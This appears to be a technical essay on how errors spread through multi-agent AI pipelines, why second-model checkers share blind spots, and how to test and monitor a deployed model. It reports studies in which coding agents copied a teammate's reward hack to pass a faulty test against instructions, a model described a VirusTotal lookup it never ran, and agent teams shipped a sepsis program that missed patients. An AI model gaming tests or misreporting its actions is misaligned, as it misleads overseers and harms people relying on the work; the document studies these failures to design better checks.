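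Other evidence suggests that adding agents alone is unlikely to help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that multi-agent systems had about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent, and that designs with a verification step contained errors better. Stronger models may not help either. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that larger models defer more to what earlier agents wrote, partly because those agents' explanations are more persuasive.

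### Calculating the spread in advance

A team designing a pipeline would like to know, before using it, which errors will reach the end. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes REPA, a method that measures each agent separately and then combines the measurements.

Researchers run the same task twice, once normally and once with an inserted error. A model then scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs. If the inputs differ by 0.6 and the outputs by 0.3, the agent's response is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Repeating this over about 100 tasks gives a reasonably stable estimate.

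To predict the effect on the final output, REPA multiplies the responses along each path from the error to the end, then adds the paths together:

predicted change = size of the error × Σ (product of the responses along each path)

Suppose a researcher agent with a response of 0.5 sends its notes to an analyst with a response of 0.8 and a fact-checker with a response of 0.2. Both report to an editor with a response of 1. The path through the analyst contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 and the one through the fact-checker contributes 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1, so half of the original error should reach the final text. The full method uses a small table of numbers for each agent instead of a single response, because a factual error in the input can produce a different kind of error in the output, such as an irrelevant answer. It also separately estimates how strongly one agent's output affects the next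 agent's input.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six team designs and three Qwen models. The rank correlation between the predicted and observed spread averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that went directly from the original error to the final output. This correlation measures how well REPA orders the set-ups from least to most vulnerable. REPA's average error in predicting the size of the change was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. REPA is therefore more useful for finding the weak point in a design than for forecasting how much damage an error will do. Its forecasts are also limited to how much the text will change, and a changed text can still contain the right answer.

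In the same experiments, when Yu and colleagues put a factual error into one agent's input, the teams' accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When they put the same error into the task description that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The other agents could often outvote or correct a single misinformed agent, but they couldn't do this when they had all read the same false statement.

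An error can reach the whole team by a slower route if agents pick it up from each other. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in much the same way as the spread of a disease. If each colleague that holds a false claim passes it on with probability β in a given round, and m colleagues hold it, an agent picks it up with probability

1 − (1 − β)ᵐ

In teams where the agents could all talk to one another, the best-fitting β was 0.37, which gave an agent with three misinformed colleagues a 75% chance of adopting the claim in the next round. Agents that held the claim dropped it in only about 2.5% of rounds, and by the end 98% of the agents held it. In a layered chain, β was 0.92 and 92% of the agents held the claim at the end. Xie and colleagues planted the claims and fitted the rates to the results, so these figures describe their teams and may not carry over to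 others. The very low recovery rate is more worrying than the rate of spread, because when so few agents recover, even a slow spread will eventually reach nearly all of them.

### Copying a teammate's shortcut

Agents can copy methods as well as facts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Vaid instructed them not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. Agents that cheated wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test.

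Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated once the record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. An automated check applied the "accepted" label based only on whether the code passed the tests, so its error in effect became permission for the whole team to cheat.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one in the record still cheated. The record contained working code for a test that honest code could not pass. Coding agents that omit a safety check that is also missing from the surrounding code may be responding to examples in a similar way.

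Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. Switching to a fresh agent also reduced cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat.

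About 80% of the 20,111 agents in the study ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so Claude models are not immune. Every task included an impossible test, which is a strong temptation to cheat, while most ordinary work offers an honest way to succeed.

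### When no agent is responsible for the whole

A team can also produce a bad result even when every member does its own part properly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

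The teams' programs missed more sick patients than the single agents' programs did. The share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower with a team for Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points lower for Opus 4.7. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another.

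Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed that it would harm patients, and whether any tried to fix it. The teams did all three less often, and these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. Agents tended to stay within their assigned parts even when they saw a problem elsewhere. In human organisations, this is called diffusion of responsibility, in which each person assumes that someone else will act. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

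Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to give one agent the job of testing the finished program and the authority to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent told to take responsibility for safety. All the models were from Anthropic, and the tasks were designed to make safety conflict with cost, so the gaps in everyday projects may be smaller.

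### Where to put the gates

Most teams cannot check every handoff carefully. *Sherlock* (2025) compared ways of placing the same number of checks and found that accuracy was higher when they were placed where errors had the most effect than when they were spaced evenly or at random. To do this, a team must first find out where its errors come from, for example by tracing a few dozen wrong results back to the stage that caused them.

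The Snowball experiment supports placing a gate after the first stage, but all its errors were inserted at that stage. At the judge's detection rates, a gate there would catch 72 of 100 such errors, and a gate at the end would catch 51. If only 70 of the 100 errors arose in the first stage and the other 30 arose later, the early gate would catch about 50. The late gate would catch about 51, and perhaps a few more because the later errors would have had less time to change form, so the two gates would work about equally well.

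An early gate is most valuable just before a stage that discards information, such as one that turns figures into prose or an explanation into a one-word verdict. Singh and Pawar also suggest placing gates where parallel branches meet and before an agent writes to a shared memory, since everything that later reads the memory will inherit its errors. Yu and colleagues' results are a strong reason to check the shared task description first. It is usually short, and a mistake there does several times as much damage as the same mistake in one agent's input.

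Each gate also needs something to compare the output with. A pipeline can send the original source along with every output, so that the Reviewer receives the filing as well as the report. Without the source, extra gates mostly repeat the same consistency check, and a wrong figure that is consistent with the rest of the report will pass all of them.

Some errors exist only in the combined result, so no check between stages can catch them. For example, a trial refund on a copy of one real order from the old shop would have exposed the mistake in the online shop's refund code.

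## Why a second model may repeat the first one's mistake

When a gate has no reliable source to compare an output with, a second model often reviews the first one's work instead. The idea comes from engineering, where critical machines carry spare parts in case the originals fail. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. But two models may tend to miss the same errors, in which case more than 1% would get through.

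### The joint-miss formula

If each checker misses a share p of the errors, the share that both miss is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their misses. At r = 0 the misses are independent, and at r = 1 both checkers miss exactly the same errors, so the second adds nothing. For two checkers that each miss 10%:

| r | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
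|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At r = 0.5, more than five times as many errors get past both checkers as would if they erred independently, though the second checker still catches nearly half of what the first missed.

For checkers with different miss rates p and q, the formula becomes

pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

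and the result can never exceed the lower of the two rates. A more accurate checker can therefore help as much as a more independent one. Two checkers that each miss 10%, with r at 0.4, jointly miss 4.6%. Lowering r to 0.3 brings this down to 3.7%, but keeping r at 0.4 and using a second checker that misses only 5% brings it down to 3.1%.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) observed this trade-off in 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. Small classifiers called probes read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. The average correlation (r) was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another type of probe it was slightly higher.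 Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team's choice of two models matters much more than whether they come from different families.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

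In an experiment where students separately wrote versions of the same program, six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and students who had never met made the same mistakes there. For example, more than one programmer who used angles to check whether three points lie on a line forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero.

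In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents the same specification, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of a million inputs. If failures were independent, the expected number would be 115. The most common mistake was again geometric. To find the smallest circle that encloses three points, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by agents from several companies.

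Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the method. But one program produced 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and without it the average is about 173 per program. Voting was very effective at overruling that program but much less effective against mistakes that many programs shared.

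### Shared mistakes among language models

The largest study of shared errors in language models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and 349 models' answers on another 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on the second, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

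These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while r measures whether they tend to be wrong on the same questions. A team that compares two models' answers needs to know both, because it can tell that something is wrong if the two wrong answers differ. If the only possible answers are "benign" and "malicious", two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so r is enough.

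In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between models, adjusting for accuracy because two good models often agree simply by both being right. They had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

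Newer models still share many errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. This 5.2% share is more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predict. Some of these problems may have a faulty answer key, which would make every model look wrong. The form of the question also mattered. In a set of 79 science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly when they could choose from a list, but all the models failed on ten when they had to write the answer themselves. Most pipeline work is closer to writing an answer than choosing from a list.

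A panel of models is therefore worth fewer votes than it has members. If k judges have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average r of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes the panel worth 2.2 votes. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

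A majority vote among models can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

It is less clear whether errors become more alike as models improve. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems and found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. This conflicts with the two studies from 2025, but those used multiple-choice questions, where a plausible wrong option can mislead every good model. In programming, weak models may all fail on the same basic cases. A team should probably measure the overlap on its own work before assuming either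 trend.

### Where the correlation comes from

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists what two models can have in common. They usually learned from much of the same public text and code, so they share its gaps and bad habits even when different companies trained them. One may also have learned from the other's outputs (distillation), or both may have learned from a third model, and customers often can't tell whether this has happened. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

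Models in the same pipeline often share instructions too. If both models are instructed that prices are in cents, both will approve the online shop's faulty refund code. Rewording the instructions doesn't make the models independent. Kohli tried different wording, a different order of options and a higher temperature, and the correlation r hardly changed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

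Shared evidence may be the most important source of shared mistakes in practice. Two models from rival companies that both rely on the accountant's calendar entry could have an r close to 1 on such cases, even if they rarely make the same mistakes elsewhere.

### Estimating r from a table of joint errors

To estimate r, a team needs a set of cases with known answers. Suppose it plants 400 faults in its code and has two models review all of it separately:

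| | Second model misses | Second model catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model misses | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| First model catches | 22 | 338 | 360 |
| Total | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Each model misses 10%, so independence predicts that both would miss 4 faults. They both missed 18. To get r, multiply the two cells on which the models agree, subtract the product of the two on which they differ, and divide by the square root of the product of the four totals:

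r = (18 × 338 − 22 × 22) / √(40 × 360 × 40 × 360) = 5,600 / 14,400 = 0.39

The estimate is rough because it is based on 18 joint misses. The true joint miss rate could easily be between 3% and 7%. Kohli's results stabilized after about 200 cases, but those models were wrong on about a third of them. Checkers that rarely miss need many more cases to give a stable estimate.

A second model can be useless as a checker even when r is only moderate. In Knight and Leveson's data, one version failed on 323 inputs, and another failed on all of those and 613 more. The second version would never have exposed a failure of the first, but r is only 0.59 because the unequal failure rates limit its maximum. Counting how many of the first model's misses the second one catches is a more direct check.

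Planted faults may also make the second model look better than it is, since they may not resemble the first model's mistakes. Ghanem proposes dividing the second model's miss rate on the first model's faults by its miss rate on faults from other sources. A ratio above 1 suggests that the two models share blind spots. For example, if the second model misses 25% of the faults in the first model's code but 10% of planted faults, the ratio is 2.5.

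A team can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking two models about opposite claims. If both models accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both have accepted a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues use the rate of such cases as a minimum for shared error. The true rate may be higher, because this test misses cases where both models consistently get the answer backwards.

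### Choosing a more independent check

| Check | Main cost | Mistakes it is likely to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | One more call | Most of those the model makes consistently |
| Model from another family | One more call, and a second supplier and set-up to maintain | Those due to common training data or evidence |
| Any model with different evidence | Extra lookups and access to another source | Those due to the model's own reasoning |
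| Conventional test | An engineer's time to write it, then very little per run | Those built into the test |
| Person who hasn't seen the verdict | Minutes of skilled work per case | Those due to misleading evidence or a hard case |

Switching to another model usually helps somewhat. In Chen's experiments on difficult exam questions, the correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. If the same correlations applied to two checkers that each miss 10%, both would miss 8.2% if they used the same model and 4.8% if they used different ones. Similar accuracy is important because groups that mixed strong and weak models did worse on average than their best member.

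A team can also look for models that work differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to ordinary chat prompts by measuring how well the texts compress together, since texts with similar patterns compress better. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable groups. The method needs no answer key, but nobody has yet shown that it works for agents.

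Gathering different evidence often helps more than asking a second model. For the accountant's alert, checking whether the login came from her usual laptop would help more than getting a second opinion on her calendar, and the same model could do it. Phoning her would be better still.

A conventional test doesn't share a model's tendency to make certain mistakes, unless the model also wrote the test, as it did for the refund code. Tests are better for checking totals, file formats and permissions than for judging whether an alert is harmless.

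People seem to make less similar mistakes than models do. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most people make would have been marked correct. People also cost more than models. In the university trial, a ticket took 16 minutes by hand, which would cost $12 at an assumed $45 an hour, about a hundred times what AIDA cost per alert.

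Each added checker can also produce false alarms. If an analyst receives every alert that either of two models flags, there can be up to twice as many false alarms as with one model.

Calling the same model again still helps when its mistakes are random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's typical answer, so averaging them removed the scatter but left the model's bias. The same applies when a model classifies security alerts. Suppose it calls a particular alert benign 73% of the time. If the alert is benign, a majority vote of three calls is right 82% of the time. If the alert is a real attack, the same vote lowers the chance of catching it from 27% to 18%.

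When repeated calls to a model disagree, the case deserves a closer look. A second call can also do a different task from the first, like the separate claim check that Liu and Gao tested. For programs, though, repetition helps little. Nogueira and colleagues found that a vote among five programs from one model achieved only 24% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 44% when the programs came from different models.

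## Testing and monitoring a model in use

Published correlations and error rates were measured on other people's tasks, so an organisation has to measure how often its own pipeline goes wrong. Suppose a security centre receives 10,000 alerts a day. Ten come from attacks, but nobody knows which. The centre's model escalates 200 alerts, including about five of the ten from attacks, and closes the rest. The supplier has released a new version, and the centre must decide whether to adopt it.

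A careful team would first test a new version of the model on a fixed set of past cases. It would then run the new version alongside the old one without acting on the new one's output, and after that give it a small share of the real work. The team would monitor the model for as long as it is in use. New instructions or a new harness should go through the same checks. If the supplier changes the model without notice, monitoring is the only one of these checks that applies.

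### The centre's own cases

The fixed set contains old alerts whose correct verdicts are known, including every alert known to have been misjudged. Each alert needs the log entries and calendar pages that existed at the time, stored so that a search returns the same result on every run. The team then gives both versions of the model the same alerts, instructions and tools, and compares their verdicts.

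This takes an hour or so and catches the crudest problems, such as a broken output format or the return of an old mistake. The test itself can also fail silently. Elastic, a company that sells security software, tests models on two collections of alerts. Each collection has its own answer key, which is valid only if the other collection is absent. Mixing them would produce meaningless scores without an error message, so Elastic's test program prints the alert counts and waits for a person's approval before sending anything to a model.

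A fixed test set leaves out kinds of alert the centre has not yet seen, and it goes out of date as the company's systems change. It also becomes a less reliable test when teams adjust the instructions until the model passes. When Liu and Gao reworded their prompts to make models more sceptical, the gain on new cases was less than half the original gain. It is therefore worth keeping part of the set unseen during tuning.

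### How many cases are enough

If a model fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it gets through n cases without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent test cases without a failure. By the usual 5% standard, a model that passes all 300 could therefore have a true failure rate of up to about 1%. For n cases without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so a team that wants to rule out a rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000 such cases.

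To learn how often the model misses attacks, the centre needs to test it on 300 attacks. A random sample of 300 alerts from its queue would have a 74% chance of containing no attacks. The cases should also differ from one another, since 300 near-copies of one scanning alert amount to little more than one case. Running each case several times can reveal verdicts that change between runs, but 100 cases run 30 times still cover only 100 different cases.

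Comparing two versions usually takes far more cases than people expect. If the old version succeeds at a rate p₁ and the new one at p₂, and each runs on its own random sample, the number of cases needed per version is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning two equally good versions would appear to differ in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five.

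| Success rate falls from 80% to | Cases per version |
|---|---|
| 70% | 290 |
| 75% | 1,090 |
| 77% | 2,940 |
| 79% | 25,600 |

A team with 200 test cases will notice if a new version is much worse, but it can easily miss a drop of three points. The instruction on answer length that Anthropic withdrew in April 2026 caused a drop of roughly that size, which the company's first tests missed.

Running both versions on the same cases reduces the number, because cases that both get right or both get wrong contribute nothing to the difference. If the new version fails on a share b of cases that the old one got right, and succeeds on a share c that the old one got wrong, the number needed is about

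(1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

With b = 6% and c = 3%, the success rate again falls by three points, but about 780 cases are enough. This reduction in cases disappears if the two versions' mistakes are unrelated.

### A run without effect

In the next check, often called a shadow run, the new version receives a copy of every live alert. The harness records its verdicts, but only the old version's verdicts close tickets. This tests the new version on current alerts, including unusual ones that nobody thought to put in the fixed set, and gives realistic figures for cost and speed.

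Live alerts don't come labelled as attacks or false alarms, but the centre's analysts already label some of them in their normal work. They investigate the 200 alerts that the old version escalates each day and confirm about five of them as attacks. After four weeks, the centre has about 140 confirmed attacks and can count how many the new version would have closed.

That count is unfair to the new version, because the list includes only attacks that the old one caught. For a fair comparison, analysts must also investigate the alerts that only the new version would have escalated. At the 16 minutes per ticket measured in the university trial, 50 such alerts a day would add about 13 hours of daily work. Even a longer run won't reveal attacks that both versions close, and two versions of one model probably share many of their misses.

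Agents are harder to test in a shadow run. The harness can let the shadow version search the logs but must not let it lock an account. When the model requests a lock, the harness has to return a made-up reply, and everything the agent does afterwards depends on that reply. A shadow run also doesn't test how analysts would react to the new version's explanations, because they never see them.

### Release to a small share of the work

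The centre might next let the new version handle 5% of the alerts (500 a day) while the old one handles the rest. The new version's verdicts now close real tickets, and its explanations reach analysts. Problems that depend on other programs or people can show up for the first time. For example, the ticketing system may cut off long explanations, or analysts may stop checking because the explanations are so well written.

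Sending the new version only a small share of the alerts limits the harm it can do. If it wrongly closed every alert that was a real attack, it would miss about one attack every two days, compared with ten a day if it handled the whole queue. But the small share also limits what the centre can learn, since the new version sees only three or four attacks a week, far too few to estimate a miss rate. Common events are easier to measure. If the new version escalates 3% of alerts and the old one 2%, about 2,400 alerts, or five days' worth, are enough to detect the difference.

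Dividing the work by account or machine is better than dividing it by alert, which would spread the alerts from one attack over both versions. An analyst might then recognise the attack from the alerts the old version escalated and never notice that the new version had closed the ones it received. A short trial will also miss faults that need particular conditions, like the April bug in Claude Code that affected only sessions left idle for an hour.

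### A running total for slow change

After full release, the centre could track a simple number such as the daily count of escalated alerts. Suppose that in past records the count averages 200, with a standard deviation of 20. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means below 140 or above 260. If an unannounced update lowers the average to 180, the alarm would take about 44 days on average to go off, because a count below 140 would still be rare.

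A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) is quicker because it adds up small deviations. To detect a fall, the centre calculates each day

new total = old total + (200 − today's count) − 10

and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. The 10 is an allowance, usually half of the shift that the team wants to detect. While the average stays at 200, the allowance keeps pulling the total back towards zero. When the average falls to 180, the total climbs by about 10 a day. The centre raises an alarm when it passes 100, which is five standard deviations.

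| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated alerts | 185 | 172 | 195 | 176 | 168 | 188 | 171 | 183 | 166 |
| Running total | 5 | 23 | 18 | 32 | 54 | 56 | 75 | 82 | 106 |

None of these days looks alarming on its own, but the total passes 100 on the ninth. On average, this chart detects such a shift in about 10 days and gives a false alarm about once every two and a half years. Those figures assume that one day's count doesn't affect the next. Real alerts often come in runs of busy and quiet days, which would cause more false alarms, so a team should test the chart on its old records first. The team can keep a second total to detect a rise.

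When the chart raises an alarm, rerunning the fixed set of old cases is a good way to narrow down the cause. If the model gives the same verdicts as it did in spring, the incoming alerts have probably changed. If its verdicts differ, the cause is more likely to be the model or the harness.

The chart is poor at detecting the most important failure. If the model stopped catching attacks altogether, the daily count would fall only from 200 to 195, a quarter of a standard deviation, and the chart would take more than four months to signal the change.

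### Auditing closed alerts

To find missed attacks directly, people have to look at closed alerts. The centre's model closes 9,800 alerts a day. Only about one closure in 2,000 is wrong, but that amounts to 4.9 missed attacks a day, about half of all the attacks.

An audit of a random 2% of closures covers 196 alerts a day and finds, on average,

4.9 × 0.02 = 0.098

missed attacks, or about one every ten days. At 16 minutes each, reading 196 alerts would take 52 hours of work a day. Few centres could afford that, and a quicker look would find fewer of the misses.

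Results this sparse are hard to interpret. Even with a miss rate this high, the audit would find no missed attacks in about one month in 20. It is also slow to reveal a deterioration. Suppose the centre raises an alarm when it finds seven or more missed attacks in a month. It would raise a false alarm in about 3% of months, and if the number of missed attacks doubled, it would raise the alarm in only about 37% of months.

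Auditing risky closures more heavily can help a lot. Suppose half of the missed attacks are among the 490 closures a day in which the model's confidence was lowest. If the centre spends half of its 196 checks on those and half on the rest, it finds a missed attack about every two days. To estimate the total number of misses, it must weight each one it finds to reflect how likely that closure was to be checked. The gain depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to which closures are wrong, but the accountant's stolen password would probably be among the high-confidence closures.

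### Seeded faults

Seeded faults measure the miss rate much faster than the random audit because the team already knows the right answers. The centre could insert 20 alerts a day copied from known attacks and count how many the model closes. If the model closes 100 of the 200 alerts inserted over ten days, the estimated miss rate is 50%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The random audit would have found about one missed attack in the same ten days.

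The audit is slow because nearly every alert it covers is harmless, whereas every seeded alert tests whether the model misses an attack. About 200 seeded attacks before a change and 200 after it are enough to detect a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%.

A seeded alert needs matching entries in the logs, or the model's searches will find nothing. Empty searches alone led several of the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested to close alerts about real attacks. The harness must also stop a seeded alert from triggering a real action, such as locking an account. If the ten or so seeded alerts that the model escalates each day reach analysts without a label, the exercise also tests the analysts, and it takes more than two and a half hours of their time a day.

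The resulting miss rate applies only to the attacks that the team chose to seed. The team cannot seed a type of attack that nobody has thought of, and copies of known attacks are probably easier to recognise than the attacks that get through. Seeding also does not measure how many real attacks arrive or how many harmless alerts the model escalates. A small audit is therefore still worthwhile, mainly to find kinds of miss that the team can add to its seeds. Other pipelines would need different seeds, such as a wrong figure in a financial report or an order priced in euros.

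### Valid format and lost evidence

Many pipelines automatically check that a model's output has the right format, for example that it contains every required field. This is a simple way to prevent crashes in the next program, but people can easily mistake it for a check of quality.

Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested how format responds when evidence gets worse. The study used 60 cases based on complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. The model GLM-5.2 processed each case in three stages: a decision, an audit of that decision, and an escalation stage meant to recover from problems. Each case came in four versions. One was intact, one had lost details through compression, one had parts missing, and one contained conflicting information. Combining the three stages gives these results:

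| Evidence | Outputs | Valid format | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 177 | 48% | 48% |
| Compressed | 180 | 79% | 0% |
| Parts missing | 180 | 60% | 0% |
| Conflicting | 176 | 77% | 0% |

Format errors became less frequent as the pipeline's evidence got worse, so a team that monitored only those errors would have thought the pipeline was improving. The drop in errors is clear for compressed and conflicting evidence, but for evidence with missing parts it could be due to chance. The audit stage noted a problem in all 141 of its valid outputs on damaged evidence. The escalation stage recovered in none of its 112, which is unsurprising if it had no other source for the lost information.

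The zeros are weaker evidence of failure than they seem. The study counted an output as successful if its format was valid and a field in it judged the case to be valid. No person checked whether the judgement was right. When the evidence was damaged, a negative judgement may well have been correct, and the study would then have scored a proper warning as a failure. Among outputs with a valid format, the field was positive every time the evidence was intact and never when it was damaged.

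The study is useful to someone designing a gate. A gate that checked only the format would have passed 385 outputs based on damaged evidence, while one that also checked the judgement field would have stopped them all. This perfect split suggests that the damage was easy to see, and designers could not expect it in a real pipeline. The study is also a single run with one model. Half of the outputs on intact evidence had an invalid format, so the set-up needs repair before anyone uses it.

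### Whether the claimed lookup took place

Public benchmarks can also give false confidence. They help an organisation choose which models to try, but most test knowledge or reasoning on questions unlike its own work. Elastic gives the example of a model that does well on every public test but then calls a malicious file clean. The model described a lookup on VirusTotal, a service that checks files against dozens of antivirus programs, without performing it.

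Elastic's own evaluation tries to catch this by saving each tool call a model makes, with its inputs and results. It simulates an intrusion on a working system and gives every model the same tools and instructions. In one task, the model receives a file's hash, a kind of fingerprint, and must report what VirusTotal returns. The hash belongs to a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag by design, so the right answer stays the same from run to run. In a published example, the record includes the lookup and its result, in which 65 programs flagged the file. A model that gives the right answer without the lookup has guessed, and the evaluation limits its score to 6 out of 10.

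A pipeline in daily use could check a model's verdicts against the record of its lookups, often without a second model. If a verdict cites a figure from a lookup, a short program can search the record for that lookup and compare its result with the figure. Elastic tests model-written automation scripts by running them, so a script that reads well but doesn't run counts as a failure.

The check can confirm that a lookup happened, but not that it was the right one. In the accountant's case, for example, the model did look up her calendar.

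Elastic's evaluation is also small, with 21 prompts, three for each of seven kinds of task, all about the same intrusion. Elastic mainly found that the ranking of models changes from one kind of task to another, so a centre should choose a model for each. That may be true, but with only three prompts per task, the ranking would change by chance anyway. If one model succeeds on 80% of such prompts and another on 60%, the worse model would come out ahead in about 15% of three-prompt comparisons and tie in another 30%. This is only a rough guide, because Elastic's ten-point scores carry more information than pass or fail. And since the intrusion is real, the prompts barely test whether models raise false alarms. A customer could copy the method, but should use its own alerts and include plenty of harmless ones.

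### Testing the judge

In Elastic's evaluation, a person or a model grades the records without knowing which model produced them. This prevents open favouritism towards a supplier, but it may not prevent the bias that Goel and colleagues found, in which model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Elastic's account of its method gives no figure for how often its judge is right.

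Model judges are popular because they can grade thousands of outputs overnight, but for many tasks the standard they should meet is unclear. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, wanted a model to grade the reports that security centres write about alerts. Most of the organisations they contacted had no written criteria for a good report, so they interviewed 15 practitioners and turned the answers into a checklist. Two experienced people, one of them an author of the study, separately applied the checklist to ten real reports. They agreed on whether an item was satisfied just over 60% of the time.

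Okada and colleagues report that a model using their checklist came closer to veterans' ratings than earlier methods did. This is progress, but closeness to one expert's ratings is an unreliable measure of accuracy if two experts often disagree. In that case, a team should probably replace vague checklist items, such as whether a conclusion is "sufficiently explained", with ones that have a definite answer, such as whether the report names the affected machine.

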